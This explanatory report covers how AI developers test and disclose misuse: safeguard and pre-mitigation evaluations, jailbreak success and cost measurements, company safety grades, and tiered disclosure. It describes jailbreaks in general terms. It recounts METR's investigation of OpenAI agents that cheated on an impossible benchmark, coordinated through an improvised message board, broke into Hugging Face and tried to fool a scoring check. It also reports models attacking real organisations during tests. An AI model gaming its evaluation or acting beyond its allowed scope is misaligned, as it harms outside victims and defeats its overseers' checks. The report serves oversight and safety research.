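| GPT-4o | 70–75% | 50% | Dangerous, weak refusals | Not dangerous, weak refusals |
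| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | 10–15% | Not dangerous, strong refusals | Not dangerous, strong refusals |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | 10–15% | Not dangerous, strong refusals | Not dangerous, strong refusals |

With the limit at 60%, o1 would be suitable for release as a service if OpenAI kept its weights secure. GPT-4o would need better safeguards. The other two models might be safe even with wider access.

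Raising the level of chemistry knowledge that counts as dangerous to 80% would make all four models acceptable without any changes to them, even with published weights. GPT-4o would still comply with half of the dangerous requests, but this would be a warning about its successor rather than a reason to restrict GPT-4o.

Bowen and colleagues call their limits arbitrary and say that the exercise was not a formal safety evaluation. But any accuracy limit between 55% and 70% would sort the models in the same way, as would any compliance limit between 15% and 50%. Readers need the scores, not just a statement that a model "passed", to check this or apply a different limit.

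### Limits of the demonstration

The biggest weakness was that models were tested with safeguards to estimate what they could do without them. If a model's safety training made it worse at answering even harmless chemistry questions, the test would underestimate its ability without safeguards. Bowen and colleagues checked for this with Meta's Llama 3 models, whose safeguards they could remove. The altered models refused far less often, but their accuracy stayed about the same. The method is therefore reasonable for Llama 3, though the four closed models might behave differently.

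The test also used only 39 dangerous requests. If each request counts as a success or failure, the 95% confidence interval is roughly 7% to 30% for a compliance rate of 15%, and roughly 35% to 65% for a rate of 50%. GPT-4o clearly complied more often than the others, but the test was too small to show that the other three were below the 20% limit. The accuracy scores were more precise, with a margin of about five percentage points, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score was still close to the 60% limit.

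In the verdicts, "dangerous" means only that a model scored above a chosen limit on a test of knowledge. As with OpenAI's virology tests, a high score doesn't show that a model could help a novice cause harm. WMDP questions have four options, so random guessing would score about 25%, and Gemini's 45% was only 20 points higher.

### How refusals can hide growing ability

The same research group tested models with and without safeguards a few months later. Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, studied Llama 3 models of five sizes, from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, or weights. They estimated each model's "effective dangerous capabilities" as:

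*accuracy on questions about dangerous knowledge × share of dangerous requests the model complies with*

The *safety gap* is the difference between this figure with the safeguards removed and with them in place.

On biology, accuracy rose from about 55% for the smallest model to about 85% for the largest. Most of the original models complied with fewer than 5% of dangerous requests, but versions without safeguards complied with up to 95%. Applying 5% and 95% to the smallest and largest models gives a rough idea of the effect:

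| | Accuracy | With safeguards | Without safeguards | Safety gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest model | 55% | 0.03 | 0.52 | 0.50 |
| Largest model | 85% | 0.04 | 0.81 | 0.77 |

The results with safeguards alone would suggest that the models barely became more dangerous as they grew, but without safeguards the estimate rises by more than half. Dombrowski and colleagues found a similar pattern in the Qwen 2.5 models from the Chinese company Alibaba. They caution that two model families are too few to generalise from, and that these models had fairly basic safeguards.

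A single combined score can also be misleading. A model with 90% accuracy and 5% compliance scores 0.045, and so does a model with 30% accuracy and 15% compliance. If someone stole both and removed their refusals completely, the scores would be 0.90 and 0.30, and the second model would do little better than guessing. Readers need separate figures for accuracy and compliance to see this difference.

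The formula also assumes that a model is as accurate on dangerous questions as on the harmless ones in the test. If it is less accurate on the dangerous ones, the estimate is too high. Removing safeguards can damage a model. Some of the altered versions had ratings 10 to 30 percentage points lower on ordinary trivia questions, while others were almost as good as the originals.

### Safeguards under attack

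A high refusal rate may not survive a persistent attacker, as Meta's tests of Muse Spark suggested. Other researchers have measured this more directly.

By December 2025, the AI Security Institute had found a "universal jailbreak", an attack that works across many harmful requests, for every system it had tested. After bypassing the safeguards, its experts got answers nearly as accurate as those from a similarly capable model without safeguards. This is good evidence that an assessment without safeguards can estimate what a successful attacker would gain.

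Some safeguards had become much harder to defeat, however. Experts needed 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak for biology in one model, but more than seven hours in a model released six months later. Both jailbreaks worked on about nine in ten requests or more, so the success rates alone would have shown little of the improvement.

Protection also varied by subject. On one model, a jailbreak for biological misuse took five hours, while one for another kind of misuse took 10 minutes. Because a model's refusals can be strong in biology and weak elsewhere, its safeguards need to be assessed separately for each subject.

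The institute found almost no relationship between how capable a model is and how well it resists attack. When it compared models' scores on a general science benchmark with their resistance to attacks in a public competition, ability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in resistance. The institute thinks the effort a company puts into its defences matters more.

The institute also cautions that compliance is not the same as risk, because a model may give an answer that is wrong or that a novice can't use. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, has proposed a system that tries to account for this by rating jailbreaks partly by how much ability the attacker gains (Ferreira, 2026, *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*). Under such a system, a jailbreak that makes a weak model talk about explosives could be less serious than one that makes a strong model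 write a working attack.

The number of attempts also makes a large difference. *Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) reports that attackers succeeded about half the time when they had ten tries at prompt injection, which uses specially written inputs to get round safeguards. The success rate had been falling gradually.

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives the chance that a model's safeguards break within one attempt. In November 2026, for requests about chemical weapons, that chance was 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. Even at these low rates, an attacker who made 50 independent attempts would have about a 51% chance of getting past Astra's safeguards at least once and about a 95% chance with Neon's. Real attempts aren't independent, and a company may ban the attacker long before the fiftieth. A low failure rate therefore gives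 much more protection when the company also monitors its users.

In July 2026, FAR.AI attacked four leading models under identical conditions to measure the cost of making each one reliably help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol resisted, while Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be made to help reliably for less than $300. A price is easier to relate to real attackers than a percentage. For example, a few hundred dollars would deter almost nobody who was serious about building a weapon.

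Strong refusals can make a model less useful to ordinary users. A model that refused everything would get a perfect score on a test of only harmful requests. The index in Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) therefore also measures how often models answer harmless requests on the same subjects, though it gives more weight to refusals. It tests open-weight models without separate safety filters, since a motivated attacker could run them that way.

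Artificial Analysis also plots refusal rates against general intelligence. This plot resembles the four-way comparison, but general intelligence is a poor measure of dangerous ability. A small model trained only on biological data might do badly on a general test and still be useful for designing a dangerous protein.

### Objections

Bowen and colleagues consider several objections to requiring both results. One is that a single sound safety argument should be enough. On this view, a developer needs to show either that the model couldn't help anyone cause serious harm even if it never refused, or that its safeguards never fail, whatever it could do without them.

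The logic is correct, but neither argument is likely to be that secure in practice. The AI Security Institute's results are a reason to doubt any claim that safeguards won't fail. Arguments that a model lacks dangerous abilities can also be fragile. Some developers justify publishing a model's weights by saying that they removed dangerous material from its training data. The AI Security Institute's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026) found that this filtering worked well in protein models and did little damage to their other abilities, but that further training might undo its effects.

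*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) makes the best case for relying on an argument about safeguards alone. Its hypothetical developer hires experts to attack the safeguards and estimates how much effort it takes to get past them. The developer then uses a mathematical model to estimate how much that effort would discourage misuse, and keeps updating the result after release. This is much more convincing than a refusal rate. But judging whether the remaining risk is low still requires some idea of what people could do once they got past the safeguards, which a pre-mitigation assessment provides.

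Another objection, which Bowen and colleagues accept, is that tests understate what models can do, so results from a model without safeguards may be falsely reassuring. Tests of safeguards have the same problem, because a later attacker may be more skilled than the testers. The most reassuring of the four verdicts, that a model is harmless and has strong refusals, therefore has the weakest support, because it depends on testers having missed nothing in either test.

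The framework also leaves out misalignment, in which a model pursues harmful aims of its own. A model could refuse every malicious request and still deceive its developer or break into a computer while doing an innocent task. Results without safeguards still help somewhat here, because a model can't use a hacking skill it doesn't have. Refusal rates help much less, since they measure how a model responds to harmful requests from people. Developers need other tests of what a model does when nobody has asked for anything harmful.

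The most practical objection to making a helpful-only model is that someone could steal it or an employee could misuse it. A thief who can already take the ordinary weights would probably gain only modestly more from the helpful-only model, because Dombrowski and colleagues found that removing safeguards took relatively little computing power. The added risk is greater from staff and outside testers who can use the helpful-only model but couldn't have removed the safeguards themselves. A company can reduce this risk by giving few people access, recording what they do and deleting the model when it is no longer needed.

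However, tests can do harm even when the model's weights are secure. In August, Muncaster (2026) reported in *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* that models from Anthropic and OpenAI had attacked real people and organisations during tests by the AI Security Institute. A model that answers chemistry questions can do little damage by itself, but one that is trying to break into computers needs to be tested in an environment it can't escape.

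## How outsiders compare companies and check their claims

People outside an AI company can compare what different companies publish and check a company's claims against its own policies, its later conduct and other people's tests. Most of them can't test its models without safeguards or read the conversations behind its misuse cases. The broadest comparison is the *AI Safety Index* from the Future of Life Institute. Its fourth edition, published in July 2026, covers nine companies and uses evidence up to 3 June.

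### What each company publishes

The table combines the institute's grade for risk assessment with its evidence on the two kinds of disclosure. The rows for Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta include documents those companies published later in 2026. The other rows are current as of June.

| Developer | Grade | Misuse reports | Assessment without safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | Three in 2025 and one in September 2026 | Helpful-only versions in tests on weapons, AI research and influence operations |
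| OpenAI | C+ | Nine by February 2026, and several more by October | Versions with fewer refusals for outside testers; some helpful-only scores for GPT-6 Astra |
| Google DeepMind | C+ | One, in January 2025 | Results compared with capability thresholds, but no mention of a helpful-only version |
| Meta | D+ | None listed | Risk ratings with and without safeguards for Muse Spark, updated in July |
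| xAI | D− | None found | Scores for a version without safeguards, but no risk rating |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) | F | None listed | None; one hacking score, published outside any risk assessment |
| Alibaba | F | None listed | None |
| DeepSeek | F | None listed | None |
| Mistral | F | None found | None |

The grades are a poor guide to whether a company tests models without safeguards, shown in the last column. Google DeepMind got the same grade as Anthropic and OpenAI, although the evidence on Gemini 3.1 Pro mentions no version that complies with harmful requests. xAI tested a version without safeguards and got a D−. The grade also covers outside testing, rewards for people who find flaws, and trials with human participants, and xAI had published no tests of whether its model could speed up AI research. Readers who want to know which companies test without safeguards therefore have to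 look at the evidence behind the grades. In its summary, the institute credits the leading companies as a group with testing helpful-only models, which obscures the differences between them.

OpenAI has the longest list of misuse reports, but it told the institute that it had no written policy requiring it to notify any outside body about serious incidents. Anthropic adds some figures to its case studies, including how many accounts it has banned and how many users have appealed.

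An empty entry under misuse reports doesn't mean there was no misuse. The Chinese companies must by law report some misuse to the authorities, but the public can't check those reports.

A company that publishes little can still have a model that behaves well. On HELM Safety, a Stanford benchmark that includes harmful requests and attempted jailbreaks, Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Max scored 0.98 out of 1, compared with 0.97 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 0.96 for Claude Opus 4.7. Outsiders can run a test like this on any released model without the company's help. But HELM Safety tests models with their safeguards on, so it can't measure what Qwen could do without them.

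### How the index grades companies

The institute's staff collect evidence on 37 indicators, mostly from public documents. In April 2026 they also sent the companies a survey, which Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai answered. Seven outside experts, each covering the areas they know best, then use a written scale to grade the companies from A to F. For risk assessment, a C means partial assessments with uneven methods and little outside input. The institute averages the experts' grades in each of six areas, then averages those six grades to get an overall grade.

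Neither kind of disclosure has much influence on that overall grade. Risk assessment has six indicators, three of which concern tests of dangerous abilities. Misuse reports are part of one indicator out of ten in another area, information sharing. The experts choose their own weights, but if they treated all the indicators within an area equally, the shares would be:

- tests of dangerous abilities: *3/6 × 1/6 = 1/12*
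- misuse reports: at most *1/10 × 1/6 = 1/60*

A company could therefore stop publishing misuse reports and keep the same overall grade.

Small differences in the overall grade also mean little. OpenAI scored 2.28, just below the 2.3 needed for a C+. The institute's main table lists its grade as a C, but a line elsewhere in the same document lists it as a C+.

As in 2025, the institute can't verify what companies tell it. It also admits that it often can't distinguish a company with poor practices from one that has good practices but discloses little about them. This favours companies that write well about safety, because a company may get credit for a badly run test that it describes convincingly, while another may lose marks for keeping good work secret.

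Two of the ten indicators for information sharing also reward cooperation with the institute. One is whether a company answered the survey, and the other is whether it endorsed a statement the institute promotes that calls for a ban on developing superintelligence. A company could have good reasons for refusing either.

The evidence also contains mistakes. The institute lists OpenAI's misuse report of May 2024 under the title of a different one from that August. It praises Meta for including catastrophic risks in its bug bounty, a scheme that pays outsiders for finding flaws, but the scheme described in the institute's own evidence is restricted to privacy and security problems. These errors are easy to find only because the institute publishes its evidence. The experts' individual grades are confidential, so nobody can check them this way.

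SaferAI, a nonprofit, rates companies' safety frameworks in more detail than the institute does, and the institute uses SaferAI's indicators for that part of the index. Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index, which began in 2023, compares companies' overall openness about their models. The jailbreak rankings from FAR.AI and Gray Swan don't depend on a company's honesty, because the researchers attack the models directly. The researchers can show that a safeguard fails, but not what the company knew about the model when it released it.

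### How a public claim becomes a check

A company is easier to hold to account when it publishes a dated claim, because outsiders can then check the claim against other evidence that should agree with it.

The simplest comparison is with a company's earlier promises. In February 2026, Anthropic replaced binding commitments in its Responsible Scaling Policy, including one to consider pausing development, with recommendations for the whole industry, and said it did not commit to following them on its own. The index's reviewers could identify this as a retreat because the older version was public. They found similar retreats at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta.

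Outsiders can also compare a claim with independent tests, such as SecureBio's tests of GPT-6.2 Astra, or with the record of misuse. If a company rates a model as harmless and criminals then use it to do serious damage, the company should explain the discrepancy.

A company's assessment can be right even when a misuse case seems to contradict it. Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.7 couldn't manage a network of invented personas without substantial human direction, yet the dating-app studio used Claude to run thousands of them. Both can be true because people at the studio directed the scheme. The comparison still reveals a weakness in the assessment. Anthropic had tested whether the model could run a deceptive campaign by itself, and a good result on that test offers little reassurance if an organised group can do the remaining work.

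### Checking the claim that nobody misused Fable

Anthropic's statement about which models people misused is harder to assess. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes Claude Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting software flaws than any other model and almost all human experts. Anthropic wrote that Claude Fable 5's stronger safeguards kept it from offering attackers any such unique abilities.

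If the assessment is right, Fable should rarely appear in serious hacking cases. Anthropic's September 2026 misuse report said that none of its cases involved Fable or a Mythos-class model, apart from one attempt at illicit distillation. This is consistent with the assessment, but the report would probably have looked much the same if the safeguards had been weak.

One reason is that attackers had little time to use Fable. Anthropic released it on 9 June, suspended it on 12 June under a government order, and restored it on 1 July. The misuse report covers December 2025 to August 2026, so Fable was available for only about nine weeks of those nine months. Investigations also take time. Anthropic disclosed the 2025 espionage campaign two months after detecting it.

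Price may also have kept attackers away. From 8 July, subscribers had to pay for Fable with usage credits. A criminal who could do the same task with an older Claude model had no reason to pay more for one that blocked more requests.

Anthropic's records could also hide some attempted attacks on Fable. Blocked requests go to Claude Opus 4.8, so someone who begins an attack on Fable could appear in the records as a user of Opus.

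Some evidence points the other way. Anthropic could probably detect misuse of Fable more easily than misuse of its other models, because it required customers to let it keep their data for 30 days, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic's account of Zhipu, which reportedly gave up on copying Fable's hacking skills, is also more informative than an absence of cases, because it describes an attempt that the safeguards hindered. But that account comes from Anthropic, whose safeguards are in question.

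A rough calculation shows how little the absence of cases proves. Suppose a reader begins with even odds that Fable's safeguards are strong. If they are strong, the chance of seeing no published hacking case by August might be 95%. If they are weak, it might still be 70%, given the short period and the delays. The probability that they are strong, after seeing no case, is then:

*0.95 / (0.95 + 0.70) ≈ 0.58*

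The reader's estimate has risen from 50% to 58%. After a year of wide use, there might be only a 20% chance of seeing no case if the safeguards were weak. Seeing none would then raise the estimate from 50% to about 83%. These numbers are invented, but with any reasonable choice, the absence of cases means more when attackers have had longer to try.

WDBO, a Florida radio station, reported that Anthropic said it couldn't claim its models are harmless. In its study of banned accounts, Anthropic separated evidence about how people misuse widely available models from evidence about what its Mythos models can do.

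### What outside testers can verify

An outsider who receives a model without safeguards can check a company's assessment directly. The amount of access testers get varies widely, according to evidence the Future of Life Institute collected in the first half of 2026.

OpenAI and Meta gave outside testers the most access, letting them use helpful-only versions without filters. Google DeepMind turned off the filters but did not report removing the model's own refusals. Anthropic gave the AI Security Institute early versions of Claude Opus 4.7 and, for some tests, the model's full written reasoning, but did not say whether those versions still refused harmful requests. By August, the institute had tested Claude Mythos 5 with its normal safeguards removed.

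xAI's documents didn't specify any outside testing before release. Z.ai told the Future of Life Institute that it had commissioned none, and the researchers found no public mention of any at Alibaba, DeepSeek or Mistral.

Outside testers also have limited time. The longest continuous access that OpenAI or Google DeepMind gave one before release was between two and three weeks, and the testers could send only a limited number of requests.

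Testers can't always publish what they find. OpenAI lets them write freely about tests of released models, but they need its approval to publish the results of pre-release tests. It also has the final say over what appears in its system cards. Google DeepMind writes its own summary of its testers' findings. Both companies pay testers and say the payment doesn't depend on the results. The American and British government institutes have no financial ties to OpenAI, which makes them better placed to contradict it. However, they sometimes prefer to keep their full findings private.

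Meta's outside testers finished before the company put Muse Spark into broad internal use, while OpenAI's finished after GPT-5.5 was already in broad use inside the company. The work of OpenAI's testers could inform the decision to release the model publicly, but it came too late to prevent harm during internal use.

Auditing a company's own tests is different from running new ones. An auditor would check whether the company reported its results accurately and whether those results justify its conclusions. The Future of Life Institute found no sign that any of the nine companies had commissioned such an audit for the models in the index. Outsiders therefore have to trust the company for some of the results they rely on most, including OpenAI's scores for its helpful-only models.

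### METR's investigation of OpenAI

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Nobody had told them to attack it, so this wasn't misuse, but it contrasts with the misuse cases because outsiders got to examine the evidence.

OpenAI invited METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, to investigate. Two METR staff and a contractor from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at the company. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes what they found. The agents were working on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which a model has to break into software through a particular flaw and retrieve a hidden piece of data, known as a flag. Some tasks were impossible by mistake, and the agents given them looked for ways to cheat. These agents discovered that they could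 leave messages for one another in a system meant for installing software.

Roughly 1,200 agents used this improvised message board, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. The agents soon worked out how to produce the flags without breaking into anything, but held back because they wrongly believed the scoring program would check how they had got them. Much of their work, including the attack, was an attempt to understand or fool this imagined check.

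According to The Decoder, OpenAI had reported that the agents broke in to steal solutions to the benchmark. METR changed that public account by finding that the agents seemed mainly interested in how the scoring worked. This matters for prevention because locking away the answers wouldn't stop agents that are trying to tamper with the scoring.

METR could reach this conclusion because it could examine the raw records, which no reader of a misuse report can do. OpenAI first supplied about 285 transcripts it had found by searching for signs of the break-in. After METR pointed out that this selection was incomplete, OpenAI invited the investigators back and gave them 1,196 transcripts from a much simpler search. The investigators then took 100 random messages from the board and tried to trace each one to the agent that wrote it. They concluded that they had transcripts for the agents behind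 well over 95% of the relevant activity.

The investigation had serious limits, which METR disclosed. OpenAI set the dates the investigation covered, could remove non-public information from the report, and limited direct quotations of the agents' reasoning to 30 snippets. METR couldn't run the main model involved, and relied heavily on another OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to read transcripts that were often millions of tokens long. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 of free computing credits. The investigators worried that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future. They said this affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions, but they stood by their conclusions.

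The case also shows how quickly a published assessment can go out of date. In its system card for GPT-5.5, OpenAI reported no evidence that the model had the long-range autonomy to cause harms such as sabotaging research inside the company. The attack involved the newer GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased internal model. OpenAI's claim about GPT-5.5 may have been correct, but it did not help anyone judge those models.

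METR has asked companies to keep systematic records of such incidents and to let independent researchers investigate the worst ones, or at least review the company's investigation. The same arrangement could work for a disputed misuse case, though investigators would also have to protect the privacy of users and victims.

### What consequences have followed

On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, the Los Angeles Times reported. The allegation is still unproven, and METR's findings don't settle it because METR agreed with OpenAI not to investigate how effective the safeguards were or how extensive the security breach was.

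Public documents could matter in a case about what was foreseeable, because they are dated evidence of what a company believed. If OpenAI had warned that its models could break into well-defended systems, the state could cite the warning as evidence that the company knew the danger, and OpenAI could cite it as evidence that it took the danger seriously. Because a warning could be used against the company, its lawyers might conclude that it is safer to write less.

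On 12 June 2026, three days after Claude Fable 5 was released, the US government barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Greenberg Traurig, a law firm, called the ban the first known American use of export controls of this kind.

Published assessments seem to have played at most a small part in the order. It came after the government learned of a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way to get Fable to identify software flaws despite its safeguards. In one case Fable also wrote code to exploit a flaw. Anthropic complained that the government's letter gave no details of the security concern, and that officials had given it only verbal evidence. Anthropic had publicly described what the model could do without safeguards, which may help explain why a way around them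 alarmed officials. But its accounts of the dispute don't show that anyone in government relied on those descriptions.

In its defense, Anthropic said it had given the same tasks to older and less capable models, including some from its competitors. It reported that several of them found the same flaws and that every model, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit. If so, the Amazon researchers had got past a safeguard without gaining any ability that attackers lacked, and the incident was evidence that Fable's filters could fail but not that this failure was dangerous.

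Anthropic and several partners later proposed scoring jailbreaks on four questions:

- How much ability does the attacker gain beyond existing tools?
- How many different tasks does the jailbreak work on?
- How easily can someone turn it into an attack?
- How easily can someone find it?

Anthropic says the Amazon technique would score very low on the first question, but the company had an obvious interest in getting its product back on sale. It also says that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US Department of Commerce, tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extremely strong.

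The government approved Mythos 5 for some American organisations on 26 June, though according to Fortune (2026) it was still unclear what Anthropic had to do to satisfy officials. Four days later, the government lifted the controls on both models. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called the result a "fragile truce". Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time but also blocked more harmless coding requests.

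CyberScoop quoted Christopher Padilla, who ran export administration at the Commerce Department under George W. Bush. He was glad that the controls had gone but criticised the episode as "ad hoc, transactional policymaking". Anthropic agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a legal process with clear technical standards. It warned that a general rule of recalling models over one narrow jailbreak would stop almost every new release in the industry.

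### Does disclosure change anything?

Sceptics doubt that disclosure achieves much when nobody who reads it has the power to act, and the companies' safety frameworks provide good evidence for their view. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported that the voluntary system had begun to erode before governments had created a durable alternative. Some of the weakened promises now depend on what competitors do. The index's reviewers thought this encouraged a race to the bottom, since each company can cite the others as a reason not to stop. One reviewer said that Anthropic's retreat had undermined frameworks "across the board", but Anthropic's overall grade stayed at C+.

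The frameworks also leave the important decisions with company leaders. OpenAI's leaders can overrule its Safety Advisory Group. The reviewers couldn't identify anyone at Google DeepMind who could stop a release without the executives' agreement, and they found that Meta's framework gives its board no power over releases. Outsiders can embarrass a company by pointing out a contradiction in its system card, but they can't delay the product.

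The Fable suspension partly answers the sceptics. A finding by outside researchers led to action within days because it reached people with the power to act. But the case also supports the sceptics' main point, since the finding went to the government privately and Anthropic's public documents played little part. The episode also suggests that people with that power need an agreed way to judge how serious a jailbreak is. Without one, the government shut down a widely used model over a technique that, by Anthropic's account, gave attackers nothing new.

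METR's investigation is better evidence that disclosure can be useful even when no law requires it. METR corrected the explanation of an important incident, and other companies can use the corrected explanation to design safer tests. But the investigation depended on OpenAI's agreement, whereas aviation accident investigators don't need an airline's permission to examine a crash.

Voluntary disclosure also exposes the companies that disclose most to criticism. Critics could accuse Anthropic of breaking its promise to consider a pause because it had made that promise in public. Mistral and DeepSeek, which had published no safety framework, got failing grades but could not be accused of breaking a promise of that kind.

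## What is kept from the public, and who receives it

Developers leave a lot out of their public reports, sometimes for good reasons. A working jailbreak could help the next attacker, and a user's conversations may contain medical or family details unrelated to the misuse. But developers can also use these reasons to withhold information that would only embarrass them. Some of the withheld details still reach outside recipients, such as rival developers, the police or government laboratories, and it matters what those recipients can do with them.

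### Reasons for withholding

The table lists six common reasons for secrecy, with the facts a company can usually publish anyway.

| Reason | Details to hold back | Facts that are usually safe to publish |
|---|---|---|
| Helping attackers | Working jailbreaks, attack code, laboratory steps | The subject, how long the attack took, how often it worked, whether a fix exists |
| Tipping off suspects | Detection methods, accounts the police are still watching | The number of delayed cases, and the cases themselves once the investigation ends |
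| Users' privacy | Names and full conversations | Totals, the type of user, anonymised examples |
| Victims' interests | Names and stolen data | The number and type of victims, and how people can check whether they are among them |
| Trade secrets | Training methods, the design of filters | Scores, refusal rates, the version of the model that the company tested |
| Legal liability | Lawyers' advice | Dates, what the company saw and what it did |

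The first reason for withholding material is *information hazards*, true facts that could enable harm if they spread. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, has experts review all its material on AI and hacking before publication, according to its *AI-Cyber Workstream*. The hazard usually comes from the method rather than the result. For example, the AI Security Institute reported how many hours its experts needed to find a jailbreak but did not publish the jailbreak itself.

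A test score can still help an attacker choose which model to steal or break into. Bowen and colleagues therefore accept a lower minimum for public reports, in which a company reveals only whether a model crossed a capability threshold. But GPT-6 Astra passed or failed OpenAI's tacit-knowledge test depending on how the testers counted refusals, and readers who saw only "crossed" or "not crossed" wouldn't know that. A company that keeps the score secret can at least publish the scoring method.

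The risk of tipping off a suspect is smaller after a ban. OpenAI aims to revoke access as soon as it confirms a serious violation, so the user already knows something went wrong. Secrecy can still protect a police search for accomplices, as well as the detection method. If Anthropic had published the habits its detectors use to recognize the Bangladeshi fake-news operator, the operator could have changed them.

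Privacy rarely requires a company to withhold a whole case. In February 2026, Nimmo and colleagues described one banned user as someone associated with Chinese law enforcement, which disclosed the state connection without naming the person. If a company's totals showed a single police referral from a small country, local people might be able to work out who was referred. Grouping countries together would avoid this.

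Victims may want some details published and others withheld. People deceived by the dating apps needed to know which apps were involved, but they wouldn't have wanted Anthropic to identify them as victims. A company with a security flaw in its network may want time to fix it before anyone describes the attack.

Trade secrets and legal liability deserve more scepticism as reasons for withholding information, because they mainly protect the developer. But they do affect behaviour. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) warns that companies share less when they fear penalties, lawsuits or losing ground to competitors.

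### Different details for different recipients

Under *tiered disclosure*, each recipient gets the details it needs to act. Suppose someone uses a jailbreak to get advice on poisoning a person they met on a dating site. The developer could divide up the information like this:

- The public learns that the model gave dangerous advice and that the company has fixed the problem.
- Other developers get the jailbreak, so they can test it on their own models.
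- The dating site gets the account name, and someone warns the intended victim.
- The police get the user's identity and messages.
- A government testing body gets access to the model, so it can check the fix.

Developers often can't warn victims directly. The people on the fraudulent dating apps were the studio's customers, so Anthropic may have had no way to contact them. Publishing the apps' names and alerting Apple and Google were two alternatives.

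Constantin (2026) reports in *ChatGPT teen safety* that, since July 2026, OpenAI has also alerted parents with linked accounts when it deactivates a teenager's account over violence.

### The Frontier Model Forum agreement

In March 2025, all the members of the Frontier Model Forum signed an agreement to share safety information with one another. Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* lists three categories:

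- Vulnerabilities are flaws that weaken a model's safety or security, such as jailbreaks.
- Threats are attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model or manipulate it. Members can share information about the people responsible and their methods.
- Capabilities of concern are abilities that could cause harm on a large scale, for example by helping someone make a biological weapon.

The Forum had already tried a simpler approach by briefing researchers at member companies on jailbreaks Anthropic had published and on OpenAI's misuse reports.

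In February 2026, the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* announced that members had "successfully shared" the information the agreement covers, including security flaws and collections of jailbreaks. It didn't name the companies that had shared information or describe any incident. It also gave no totals, so readers couldn't tell how often members shared information.

The Forum's May 2026 brief lists the six companies in the pilot: Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. It says the scheme has led to "concrete safety and security improvements", but not what they were or what each company contributed. xAI, Mistral and the Chinese developers are not on the list, so a jailbreak that all six have fixed might still work on other companies' models. The Forum plans to bring in more developers and is exploring how to share information with governments.

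The agreement also leaves out many ordinary misuse cases. The dating-app studio didn't need to break into a model or use a capability that could cause a catastrophe, so its scheme doesn't clearly fit any of the three categories. A violent user who loses an account with one company and opens one with a competitor doesn't clearly fit them either. Companies can still share information outside the agreement, as Anthropic did when it told other AI companies about the dating apps.

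The agreement lets members use what they learn for nine purposes, such as improving safeguards, designing tests and detecting attackers, but informing the public is not one of them. If a member learned that a competitor had left a dangerous flaw unfixed, it could protect its own models, but the agreement doesn't clearly allow it to warn the competitor's customers.

The Forum says this kind of exchange depends on trust. It distinguishes information sharing, which is continuous and goes in several directions, from incident reporting, in which a company formally notifies an authority about a particular event. It doesn't want sharing to trigger a duty to report, because companies would then "rationally limit what they share". This argument is strong for near misses, such as a jailbreak that a company's own staff found before anyone used it, but weak for serious incidents, which the Forum accepts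 may need formal reports. The Forum still wants a narrow definition of a reportable incident, which would benefit its members.

### Government testing bodies

Bowen and colleagues propose that developers give their full methods and results to government bodies such as AI safety institutes. The institutes would write public summaries to be included in each model's system card. Developers would also have to let such bodies test the models, including versions without safeguards, under strict security rules and confidentiality agreements.

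If OpenAI had published only its conclusion from Astra's tacit-knowledge test, an institute with the full results could still have reported that the conclusion depended on how the company counted refusals, without revealing any questions. With access to a version of Astra without safeguards, the institute could also have repeated the test to check the company's score.

When Bowen and colleagues wrote in March 2025, independent evaluators mostly tested models with their safeguards on. Access has since improved, as the AI Security Institute's tests of Claude Mythos 5 showed. It is less clear how much of what the institutes learn will reach the public. By February 2026, the British, American and European institutes and their partners had agreed on some principles for testing, including transparency, but were still discussing what information to share, according to MLex's *Global AI safety institutes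 share consensus and questions on AI evaluations* (2026).

The proposal would also give more testers access to models without safeguards. Developers can reduce the risk of theft by letting officials use the model on the company's servers, so that the weights never leave. This arrangement wouldn't stop a model from attacking real people during a badly contained test, as happened at the AI Security Institute.

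Governments also have interests that could influence a summary. They may want to use a model's hacking abilities themselves or protect a successful national company. In the dispute over Claude Fable 5, the US government suspended a product on evidence that the public couldn't examine. An institute's summary would be more credible if it explained the method and the main evidence, and if the developer could publish a reply.

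### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

On 10 February 2026, a shooter killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI had closed the shooter's ChatGPT account eight months earlier without telling the police. The case became the best-known example cited by critics who say AI companies report too little.

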